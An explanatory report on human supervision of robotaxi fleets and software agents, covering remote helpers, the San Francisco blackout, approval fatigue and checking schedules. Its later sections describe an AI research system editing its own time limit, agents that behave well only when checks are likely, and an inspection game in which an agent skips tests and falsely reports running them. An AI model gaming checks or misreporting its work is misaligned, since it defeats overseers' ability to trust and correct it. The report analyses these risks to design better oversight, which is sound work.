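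Hickert and colleagues propose nearly the opposite, since their supervisor takes over just when seconds matter. The evidence on takeovers favours the Dagstuhl arrangement, provided that the car handles the last few seconds at least as well as a newly connected person would. Leaving the decision to the car doesn't solve the problem if the car can't merge safely by itself. The working group also left open whether a car always has a safe state to go to. *What is worse than a back seat driver?* (2026) questions whether remote operation should expand and recommends asking "Under what conditions should we?" instead of "Can we teleoperate?"

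Researchers also differ on what counts as oversight. According to a legal talk at the seminar, the European Union's AI Act requires someone able to intervene to oversee high-risk systems while they are in use. Another speaker counted ordinary users who investigate and publicise failures afterwards as part of oversight. By the narrower definition, reviewing an agent's work after it has taken effect isn't a substitute for on-call supervision, however many errors the review finds.

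There is also no agreed threshold for good supervision. The seminar's definition requires oversight to reduce risk "sufficiently", and its legal working group concluded that deciding what is sufficient takes a value judgement as well as legal criteria. A company could report 99.9% coverage, 80% of accidents prevented or fewer accidents than human drivers have, and each figure would measure something different. The participants proposed measuring systems with and without oversight, which would show how much the supervisors add.

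### What helps

Practice helps with complicated tasks. In the warehouse trial, students did noticeably better on their second attempt, so Rosenfeld and colleagues left out most first attempts when comparing types of advice. They saw no such improvement in the search task. Supervisors who meet a real danger twice a year can't learn to handle it from their ordinary work, so they need simulated emergencies.

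Managers can also slip test cases into the work. Airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with immediate feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again. For remote driving, a test could be a simulated merge that looks like an ordinary call. The software would have to end the test at once if a real car needed that supervisor.

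Tests would also replace the invented 80% success rate with a measured one. If each of 21 supervisors had one test per shift, the company would have about 400 results after 19 shifts. That is enough to estimate a rate near 80% to within about 4 percentage points. Waiting for 400 real dangers would take more than 2,000 shifts. But people may try harder if they recognise a test, so the simulation has to be convincing.

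Limits on workload protect against both fatigue and overload. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance. Supervisors in a large pool could rotate between answering calls, taking tests and resting, as long as enough remained available. Cummings and Mitchell's limit of 70% busy time is reasonable, but a supervisor with almost nothing to do may also lose alertness.

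Better displays can help supervisors understand a call faster. The Dagstuhl group on driving recommends telling the supervisor the type of vehicle, its location, the reason for the request and the possible actions before they take over. For a merge, the display could add the speed of each approaching car, which people are slow to judge by eye. A list of ready-made options would also save time, but it could encourage supervisors to accept the car's assessment of the problem, as the radiologists accepted wrong suggestions.

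*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026) reports that a visual alert about the state of an automated vehicle made people less likely to step in when they didn't need to. False reassurance could be dangerous, so a company should also test how people respond when such an alert gives the wrong state.

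## What has happened when robotaxi fleets shared a small pool of helpers?

Robotaxi companies already use on-call supervision on public roads. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, employs a small group of people who answer questions from its cars. These supervisors give remote assistance, which means they advise a car but don't drive it.

Much of the public information about such helpers comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask about their remote staff. The published replies begin with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from a self-driving truck company, and include a long letter from Waymo. All seven companies were defending their own practices, and outsiders can check few of their claims.

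### From the car's question to the helper's answer

A Waymo car contacts a helper when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if it could confidently carry on. Waymo's letter describes a process with four steps:

1. The car sends a request, which may be a question about the scene or a call for a path around an obstacle.
2. Software assigns the request to a free helper with a certificate for that kind of request.
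3. The helper reviews the situation and replies. The average time from request to reply is "a matter of seconds".
4. The car follows the advice or rejects it, and the helper returns to the pool.

The car keeps driving itself while it waits for a helper, and it usually resolves the question before the helper answers. Its requests are therefore like those of the purchasing agents that keep searching and withdraw a question once they find the answer. Helpers may still lose some time if they start reviewing a request before it lapses.

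The car checks a helper's advice against what its sensors detect. In an example from Waymo, a helper suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it.

A US-based team handles the most complex events, such as collisions and dealings with the police. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a helper in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The helper became involved only after the collision because Waymo leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car.

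### Forty-three cars per helper

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one helper for every 43. This ratio counts the whole fleet, so there are fewer cars on the road per helper whenever some are charging or parked. It is close to the 47 cars per supervisor that MIT News gave for merging with cooperation, but this is a coincidence, since Waymo's helpers do different work.

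By November 2026, Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,488 driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). With the same 70 helpers, that would be one for every 64 vehicles. But Waymo said in February that its cars were requesting help less often per mile and that staffing would change accordingly, so the number of helpers may have changed.

The ratio of one helper to 43 cars is very weak evidence of how often the cars need help, because the number of helpers needed also depends on how long each request takes. In February the cars drove over 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that a helper was on duty. If helpers are busy 70% of the time and a request takes 30 seconds, each helper handles 84 requests an hour, and the cars ask for help every 4 miles. If a request takes 10 minutes, each helper handles about four an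 hour, and the cars ask every 81 miles.

### Why most requests can wait

A robotaxi can usually wait for an answer, unlike a merging car, so a pool needs fewer people to handle the same load. The Dagstuhl working group favoured a similar arrangement, in which cars make the time-critical decisions themselves.

Network delays also matter less for helpers who suggest paths than for remote drivers. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, where half of the helpers work. A remote driver would experience the delay twice, once for the video and once for the command, for a total of about 300 or 500 milliseconds. In that time, a car travelling at 25 metres per second on a highway covers 7.5 or 12.5 metres, which is a long way in a merge that requires precision to within metres. A helper who suggests a path to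 a stopped car can tolerate these delays, provided that the car checks the path again before moving.

Waiting for help is safe only if the car waits somewhere safe. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car's official classification should depend on what it does while it waits. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop, it is Level 4. If it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, Level 3 is arguably more accurate, because the car depends on a person to get it out of trouble.

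### How other companies compare

Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, gives its helpers more control. They can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, and restart its systems. As a last resort they can drive it remotely, but they may take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10.

Tesla's reason for allowing remote driving is that a helper can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. But a helper driving remotely can also crash the car. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla has told regulators about a crash formally classified as a remote operator collision.

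Waymo's more limited tool lets a helper prompt a stopped car to move at 2 miles per hour from a fast lane onto the shoulder. By February 2026, helpers had used it only in training.

The table compares the seven companies. The delays come from their replies and from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

| Company | What a helper can do | One-way network delay |
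|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Advise | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a manoeuvre | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Suggest or approve a path | 300 ms to the helper, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited advice | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, or drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Advise | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Advise | 333 ms at worst |

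Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, so the most important gap in the table is the figure Tesla did not provide. For the other six companies, it would be more useful to know how long cars wait for an answer when helpers are busy.

The companies also differ in what happens when help is slow to arrive. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Zoox tracks how busy its helpers are in real time. If they are overloaded, it can bring in more people, move calls to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Removing cars limits the load before a queue forms, but only if the overload builds slowly enough for cars to leave the road.

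Helpers in similar jobs work very different hours. Aurora's helpers work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work shifts of under eight hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The shorter stretches seem wiser given Mackworth's results, although those may apply less to helpers who answer requests, because they have more to do than people who watch a dial.

### What the companies won't disclose

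None of the seven companies told Markey how often its helpers intervene. Waymo called the raw number of requests immaterial because, it said, its cars resolved most of them on their own. It treated detailed figures as trade secrets. After publishing his findings, Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the industry's use of remote helpers, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

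Nobody outside the companies can check whether they have enough helpers, because neither the number of requests nor the time each one takes is public. Seventy people might have ample spare capacity or almost none.

Percentages by type of request don't show whether a fleet needs less help overall. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only 6% by 2026, thanks to better software for changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. If other requests stayed equally common, the total fell by 89%. But the percentages would be the same if requests about obstacles hadn't fallen at all and other requests had become 141 times as common. The first explanation is far more plausible, but only the number of requests per mile could confirm it.

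### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, congestion spread, and the city advised residents to stay home.

Waymo's cars can treat a junction with a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. But they sometimes ask a helper to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that the blackout caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. Helpers fell behind, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

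Over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). The California State Assembly briefing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, so the SFCTA may have counted stops rather than individual cars. In at least 63 cases, people had to retrieve a car by hand, and city first responders moved at least two of these cars.

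At least three robotaxis obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The city also had trouble reaching Waymo because the surge slowed answers on the company's hotline for first responders. Waymo eventually suspended its service, told cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

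Waymo acknowledged the backlog, so there is little doubt that helpers were overloaded. It is less clear how much of the disruption this caused, since the traffic signals that had lost power would have caused jams anyway. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith speculated about other causes, such as the blackout disrupting wireless links or the cars rejecting all the advice they received. He also suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could compound delays beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

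### The surge in numbers

A surge can quickly overwhelm a team, as the earlier example of 21 supervisors with a normal load of 10 shows. The table assumes that calls average one minute and that each load lasts a long time.

| Offered load | Calls missed if they can't wait | Average wait if they can |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09% | Less than 0.1 seconds |
| 15 | 3.2% | 1 second |
| 20 | 13% | 46 seconds |
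| 30 | 35% | Grows without limit |

If calls can't wait, doubling the load from 10 to 20 raises the number of missed calls from about one every two hours to 158 an hour. If calls can wait, the team can keep up at a load of 20 but falls behind at a slightly higher load. At a load of 30, the team receives 30 requests a minute and finishes 21. After an hour, 540 cars are waiting, and a new request takes about 26 minutes to reach a helper. Even if the load then returns to 10, the team needs another 49 minutes to clear the queue.

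A real surge could be milder or worse than this. Cars that resolve their own requests would shorten the queue. But helpers may need longer to understand a chaotic street, and each stalled car can block others that then need help.

### Why independence failed

The Erlang formula's assumption of independent requests failed in the blackout, because a single cause reached every car in the affected districts.

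Waymo's cautious confirmation checks made the surge larger. If cars ask for confirmation at one dark signal in ten, crossing 7,000 dark signals produces 700 requests, at junctions where the cars would hardly ever ask on a normal day. A fleet twice the size would produce twice as many requests in the same blackout. Waymo had introduced the checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. But checks that helpers can easily handle for a small fleet may overwhelm them when thousands of cars follow the same rule.

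Sharing helpers between cities gives limited protection against a surge in one of them. Suppose a pool has 70 helpers, of whom 25 are normally busy, 5 of them with requests from San Francisco. If San Francisco's requests rise tenfold, they need 50 helpers, and the other cities still need 20, so all 70 are busy. Certificates reduce the protection further, because a free helper without the right certificate can't take the call.

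Shared software can also cause similar failures within a short time, even without a blackout. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Five similar events had occurred in Phoenix on a single day in April.

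Waymo's remedy included software changes and letting helpers do more when a car enters a freeway construction zone. Together these measures weren't enough, as similar incursions happened again in November, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Giving helpers more to do there also means that a software fault of this kind could send them several urgent calls at once.

### What Waymo changed

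Waymo's main response to the blackout was to reduce the number of questions its cars sent to helpers. It began giving the cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This probably does more good than hiring a few extra helpers who would be idle on most days.

However, it also removes a human check, which makes the cars less safe if helpers sometimes stopped them from making mistakes. If helpers almost always told cars to go ahead, the checks added little safety and much delay. Waymo logs every interaction, so it can tell which is true, but the figures it withheld from Markey include the number of times a helper's answer changed a car's behaviour.

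The change also works only for power outages. An earthquake or a failed mobile network could produce different questions, and might also cut the cars off from the helpers. If communications fail, Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, but such places may be scarce in a gridlocked city.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had also created a system for deciding which problems to handle first and given its hotline staff more training. The order is especially important when robotaxis block one another, as Smith saw them doing in pictures of the blackout. Suppose that all ten robotaxis stuck in the narrow street in the earlier example ask for help, and each call takes a minute. A helper who starts with the robotaxi at the front frees the whole line after one minute, while a helper who answers in random order takes 5.5 minutes on average to free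 it.

Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many helpers it had for its fleet, or when it would be able to respond faster. Without those figures, the city can't judge whether the same staff would cope with another surge.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

Helpers were in short supply during the blackout, but in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, one was available and gave the wrong answer. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a helper the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, another vehicle then passed the bus, and the helper, who was in Michigan, answered no. The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

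The seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and his office cited this case as a reason for doubt. A car can best reject bad advice when its own sensors show that the advice is wrong, as with the cyclist in the suggested path. This protection is much weaker when the car sends a question because it can't determine the answer itself.

A car could still treat the helper's answer as evidence instead of as an instruction. If helpers are right 98% of the time and the car initially sees a 50% chance that the bus's signals are active, a "no" lowers that chance to 2%. If the car starts at 90%, a "no" lowers it only to about 16%, and the car should stay stopped or ask a second person. The car in Austin may not have been that confident. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), it asked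 because other vehicles were passing the bus.

Markey's office wondered whether the helper lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Both explanations are less likely because the helper was in Michigan. The licence concern arose from Waymo's staff in the Philippines, and the Michigan centre had the shorter of Waymo's two median delays, though that particular call could still have been delayed. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the autonomous-vehicle safety specialist Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

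Most of the known school-bus violations before this one had a different cause. In a December 2025 recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its software could treat a stopped robotaxi as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive it on to clear the road. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to this fault. It had updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, two months before the helper's mistake.

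The update didn't end the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents under review happened after the update. Better-trained helpers could prevent mistakes like the one in Austin, but they can't stop a car that wrongly drives on without requesting help.

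## Does the argument carry over to software agents?

One person can now run several software agents at once, each writing code, analysing data or drafting a document. The agents share that person's limited attention much as robotaxis share a pool of helpers. But a robotaxi company decides how many helpers to employ, whereas the person running software agents decides how many to start and supervises them between other tasks.

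### How many agents do people run?

Most users of OpenAI's Codex, which writes software and does office work, still run one agent at a time. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) counted how many agents each user ran at once during a week in June 2026. About 64% of people with personal accounts and 67% of those with company accounts never ran two agents together, and most of the rest never ran more than two.

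Among OpenAI's own staff, by contrast, only 11% kept to a single agent, and 29% ran five or more at some point in the week. The median employee had 2.5 hours of agent work a day, but an employee at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours, the equivalent of three agents running round the clock. OpenAI's staff know the tools well and have no usage limits, so their usage shows what is possible rather than typical. The counts also don't measure how closely anyone supervised the agents.

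A study of another AI company is more directly about attention. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 the agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The researchers used usage records, surveys and 17 interviews, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report.

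*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that these agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person. The share of sessions that employees used to manage agents, for example by building monitoring tools, rose from 10% to 22%.

The waiting may not matter. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle software agent doesn't block a street as a stopped vehicle can, so a long wait may only mean that people started more agents than they needed. Waiting becomes a safety problem when people shorten it by approving requests without reading them.

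### Approval fatigue

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many such requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because nearly all the requests may be harmless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and each saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Only 13.6% refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

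Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The table shows what happened to the 1,053 commands.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. The testers' refusals would have stopped only six more, so a human approver would have added almost nothing.

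The testers weren't risking their own files, though, and Anthropic benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users choose the mode themselves and may choose differently for risky work.

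Users are much more critical of plans, and reject 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. A plan raises one large question about what the user wants, which the user knows better than any program. Asking a person to make fewer, larger decisions may therefore get more real judgement from them.

Experienced users seem to move from approving actions in advance to on-call supervision by themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code work without any approvals about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops. These users rely on their own sense of when to step in, and the figures don't show whether they do so at the right moments.

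### Software can wait, and people can undo much of its work

Software agents meet the condition about time more easily than the other conditions for sharing a supervisor safely. A coding agent that has stopped to ask about a database isn't in anybody's way, so its question can wait in a queue. But the agent has to stop at a sensible point, because a pause halfway through moving records between two databases could leave both unusable.

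Risk also appears to be concentrated in a small share of actions. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends two minutes on each of the eight irreversible ones. That takes 16 minutes per agent, so one person could cover 30 agents in an eight-hour day, or 21 if they are busy at most 70% of the time.

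This estimate is optimistic. Claude judged each action separately, so the classification would miss harm that builds up over many innocuous steps. Also, a reversible mistake is harmless only if somebody notices it in time. Correcting a wrong figure in a spreadsheet doesn't undo a decision that a manager has already made because of it.

### Dangerous steps are not on a map

Software agents have no equivalent of a car's map of on-ramps, because nobody can list an agent's dangerous steps in advance. As Foster explains, a conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote beforehand, while an agent works out its course of action as it goes.

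*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes an example. Sakana AI was testing a system that automates scientific research, and had set a time limit for its experiments. When experiments ran over the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Editing code was part of the system's normal work, so a trigger that looked only for unusual types of action wouldn't have called a human supervisor.

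Whether an action is safe can depend on where it is done. Sending code to a shared repository is routine if the repository is private but may leak secrets if it is public, so auto mode checks which it is. Even with such checks, auto mode allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Those commands were obviously dangerous, and a trigger will probably miss more of the subtle ones. The pairwise policy for ordering questions doesn't help here, because it assumes that an agent knows what it is missing.

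Companies may also raise the threshold for calling in a person when they are short of staff. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* mentions the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, which can adjust the thresholds at which its AI customer-service agents pass cases to staff. If a company raises these thresholds on a busy day, staff receive fewer cases even though the customers' problems haven't changed.

### Checking long work

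A merge occupies a supervisor for 15 to 60 seconds. Checking an agent's finished work can take much longer, because people now delegate large tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 25.6% of a sample of personal Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. These durations are a model's rough estimates, as Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) notes.

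Suppose checking such a task takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand, or 48 minutes. One person can then check ten tasks in an eight-hour day. If an agent completes eight tasks a day, that person can check the work of only 1.25 agents. The earlier figure of 30 agents was for approving irreversible actions, which prevents some disasters but doesn't establish that the work is correct.

A quick look at the result can miss problems with an agent's work. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers tested agents on ordinary research tasks. Some agents appeared to complete a task, but closer review showed that the result came from a shortcut or from misaligned data. The reviewer had to examine how the agent had worked, as well as what it produced, to discover this.

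### Copies of one model

A company may run hundreds of agents on the same model, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. This makes having one agent check another a less reliable way to save human attention. Suppose each agent misreads 1 task in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same task once in 10,000. If the second agent repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both misread the same task once in 200, so fifty times as many errors go unnoticed as when the mistakes are independent.

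A new version of the model can also cause a surge of questions or failures. Being able to pause is a great advantage here, because a company can often stop all its software agents and work through the backlog, whereas Waymo's cars stalled in the middle of a blacked-out city. Some errors are also easier to trace when the agents are identical copies, because once a reviewer finds a mistake in one agent's work, the company can search the others' work for the same mistake.

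### When failures depend on the checks

The staffing formulas and priority rules also assume that failures don't depend on the supervision schedule. This is mostly true on roads, because an icy ramp is equally slippery whether or not a supervisor is watching. It may be false for a software agent that behaves differently when it is likely to be checked.

Training can cause such a change without malice, because it rewards behaviour that passes the checks and so can produce an agent that behaves well only where checks are likely. In a simple case, the Road Runner agent learned to lose lives in a corner where the classifier detected no danger. Recent AI models often suspect that they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

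Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game. In the following invented version, an agent has to test each piece of code it writes. It can run all the tests, or take a shortcut by skipping some and reporting that it ran them all. The supervisor chooses whether to check the task. The agent's points represent whatever its training has led it to favour, and the company's points represent money.

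| | Supervisor checks | Supervisor doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs all the tests | Agent 0, company −1 | Agent 0, company 0 |
| Agent takes the shortcut | Agent −4, company −1 | Agent +1, company −20 |

A check costs the company 1 and always finds a shortcut before it does any damage.

Suppose the supervisor checks every fifth task. An agent that can predict the schedule runs all the tests on those tasks and takes the shortcut on the other four. Over 100 tasks, the company spends 20 on checks and loses 1,600 to shortcuts. Because the 20 checks find nothing wrong, the agent appears perfectly reliable.

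Now suppose the supervisor checks the same number of tasks but picks them at random. Each shortcut has an 80% chance of earning the agent 1 point and a 20% chance of losing it 4, so on average it gains nothing. If the supervisor checks 25% of tasks, a shortcut loses the agent 0.25 points on average, and running all the tests is the better choice. In general, random checks deter a shortcut if

chance of a check × chance that the check finds the shortcut > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

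The quality of the check therefore matters as much as its frequency. If reviewers find only half of the shortcuts, the supervisor has to check more than 40% of tasks instead of 20%. If they find only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, even checking every task is not enough.

### Keeping up the checks

When checks find nothing, a company is tempted to drop them to save money, and then the agent benefits from shortcuts again. If each side keeps adjusting to the other, the balance point is where the supervisor checks 20% of tasks and the agent takes the shortcut on 5%. A check then costs as much as the expected loss from skipping it, which is 1 (a 5% chance of losing 20). The company's total cost averages 1 per task.

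The company can do better by committing in advance to check 21% of tasks, whatever the checks find. Taking the shortcut is then no longer worthwhile, and the company's cost falls to 0.21 per task. Since random checks may be the reason a record is clean, a clean record is a poor reason to stop them.

The same reasoning applies to a trigger that calls a supervisor only to risky tasks, because an agent's behaviour may get worse wherever the trigger doesn't fire. A company can reserve some checks for the other tasks. Suppose it has 1,000 tasks and 100 checks a day, and uses 80 checks on the 80 riskiest tasks and spreads 20 at random over the remaining 920. Each of those 920 tasks has a 2.2% chance of being checked, so the penalty for a shortcut has to be more than 45 times the gain to deter it.

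Deterrence also requires that the penalty affects the agent. A fine does not affect software, so the company has to retrain, restrict or withdraw a model when it catches the model taking a shortcut. The agent must also be unable to distinguish a check from ordinary work. Reviewing real tasks after they are finished meets this condition better than staging a test, because the company can wait until the work is done to choose which tasks to review. Since these reviews happen after the agent has acted, the company still has to block irreversible actions or require approval for them in advance.

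Even if random checks have no deterrent effect, supervisors can use them to estimate how often an agent goes wrong on ordinary tasks, which they may not be able to do with checks on a predictable schedule.

### Should approval requirements relax?

In May 2026, Singapore convened scientists, AI companies and officials to agree on research priorities for AI safety and on good practice for managing agents. Under the resulting position, people decide on actions that are dangerous or permanent, and approval requirements can relax as agents prove reliable.

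The evidence on approval fatigue supports the first part. Someone who sees eight important requests a day is likely to read them more carefully than someone who sees a thousand trivial ones. The second part depends on what counts as proof. Suppose an agent has made 1,000 requests and its supervisors found none of them dangerous. If they would have recognised every dangerous request, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the agent's requests of this kind are dangerous. If they would have recognised only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the limit rises to 2.2%. And if the agent behaves better under supervision, its record doesn't show how it will behave with less supervision.

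Passi and Singh argue that putting a human in the loop doesn't make agents safe unless that person knows what the agent can and can't do, sees what it is doing, has real control over it, and can intervene in time. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done. Supervisors who lack these conditions risk becoming "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had no practical way to prevent.

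They therefore want companies that build agents to make the work easier to inspect and constrain. Organisations that use agents should give supervisors time, training and authority, and secure access to the records after an incident. The Singapore group also spreads responsibility among developers, users and others, so the two positions overlap.

Passi and Singh differ most from the Singapore group over how to respond to a long run without trouble. The Singapore group treats it as a reason to ask for fewer approvals. Passi and Singh warn that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people become complacent, as the research on over-reliance also found. But their evidence comes from fieldwork and doesn't measure how many errors their recommendations would prevent. The recommendations also take up supervisors' scarce time.

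Some of that time could come from dropping approvals that achieve little. Suppose one person's agents make 1,000 requests a day, and each takes ten seconds to approve. If the 992 requests for actions that could be undone no longer need approval, the person saves about two and three-quarter hours. That is enough to review eleven randomly chosen finished tasks for 15 minutes each.

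## Does cheaper supervision justify putting imperfect agents to work?

Hickert and colleagues conclude that clever allocation of supervisors may ease the adoption of imperfect agents. Their conclusion combines a claim about cost with a claim about safety. Companies may be able to afford supervision for agents that aren't good enough to work alone, but even with supervision, those agents may still not be safe enough for public roads.

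The researchers suggest that a company might hire remote supervisors if this were "sufficiently economical" and the connections were fast enough. They also hope that wider adoption will benefit everyone on the road. They cite work in which autonomous cars made up only 5–10% of traffic and raised its average speed by up to 57% in idealised settings, and a finding that smoother traffic could cut carbon dioxide emissions from California's highways by nearly 20%. These benefits depend on how the cars drive. The cars in the first study had learned to smooth traffic, whereas the cooperating cars in the researchers' own 2024 simulation slowed it slightly.

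### What supervision costs per car

Suppose a supervisor costs a company $40 an hour, including overheads.

| Cars per supervisor | Supervision cost per car per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | $40.00 |
| 3 | $13.33 |
| 5 | $8.00 |
| 10 | $4.00 |
| 40 | $1.00 |

Going from one car per supervisor to ten saves $36 an hour for each car, but going from ten to forty saves only another $3. A company therefore gets most of the savings while it still has plenty of supervisors, and gains little by assigning many more cars to each.

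At $40 an hour, Waymo's 70 helpers would cost about 12 cents for each mile its fleet drove in February 2026. The actual cost is probably lower, since half of them work in the Philippines. One helper for every five vehicles in the fleet would cost about $1 a mile, and one for every three about $1.70. Both costs would be lower if the ratio counted only cars on the road.

The same reasoning applies to software agents, although checking their work takes longer. If a person needs 48 minutes to check a task that would take eight hours by hand, checking costs $32 and doing the task costs $320. Skipping the check saves at most another $32, and one serious undetected error could easily cost more.

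### The cheapest team is not the smallest

To see when thin staffing stops saving money, suppose a company has 400 cars that each need one minute of help 1.5 times an hour. The offered load is 10, and calls can't wait. One missed call in 100,000 leads to a crash that costs $1 million, so each missed call costs $10 on average. The table gives costs per car per hour.

| Supervisors | Cars per supervisor | Staff cost | Calls missed | Cost of missed calls | Total |
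|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | $4.00 | Almost none | $0.00 | $4.00 |
| 20 | 20 | $2.00 | 0.2% | $0.03 | $2.03 |
| 17 | 24 | $1.70 | 1.3% | $0.19 | $1.89 |
| 14 | 29 | $1.40 | 5.7% | $0.85 | $2.25 |
| 10 | 40 | $1.00 | 21% | $3.22 | $4.22 |

The best team has 17 people. If each missed call did ten times as much harm, the best team would have 21, which would add only 40 cents an hour to the staff cost of each car. This is good evidence for the cost claim, because a company that no longer pays for one supervisor per car can be much more cautious for little extra money.

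The calculation leaves out surges and supervisors' mistakes, and four extra people would do little about either.

### How California dropped its ratio

Governments can require a minimum number of supervisors, a maximum response time, or just adequate supervision. California considered all three in 2026 while debating SB 1246, a bill on driverless vehicles.

The bill would initially have required robotaxi companies to have at least one remote supervisor for every three vehicles at all times, according to *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version. Breaking this staffing rule would have carried a $5,000 penalty. Companies would also have had to get a technician to the scene within 10 minutes of an accident or a request from first responders.

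By May, the ratio had become one to five. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) then recommended removing it. The committee argued that robotaxis would keep improving, so the law shouldn't fix a ratio suited to today's vehicles. It also wanted to wait and see how companies handled a new rule requiring them to answer first responders within 30 seconds.

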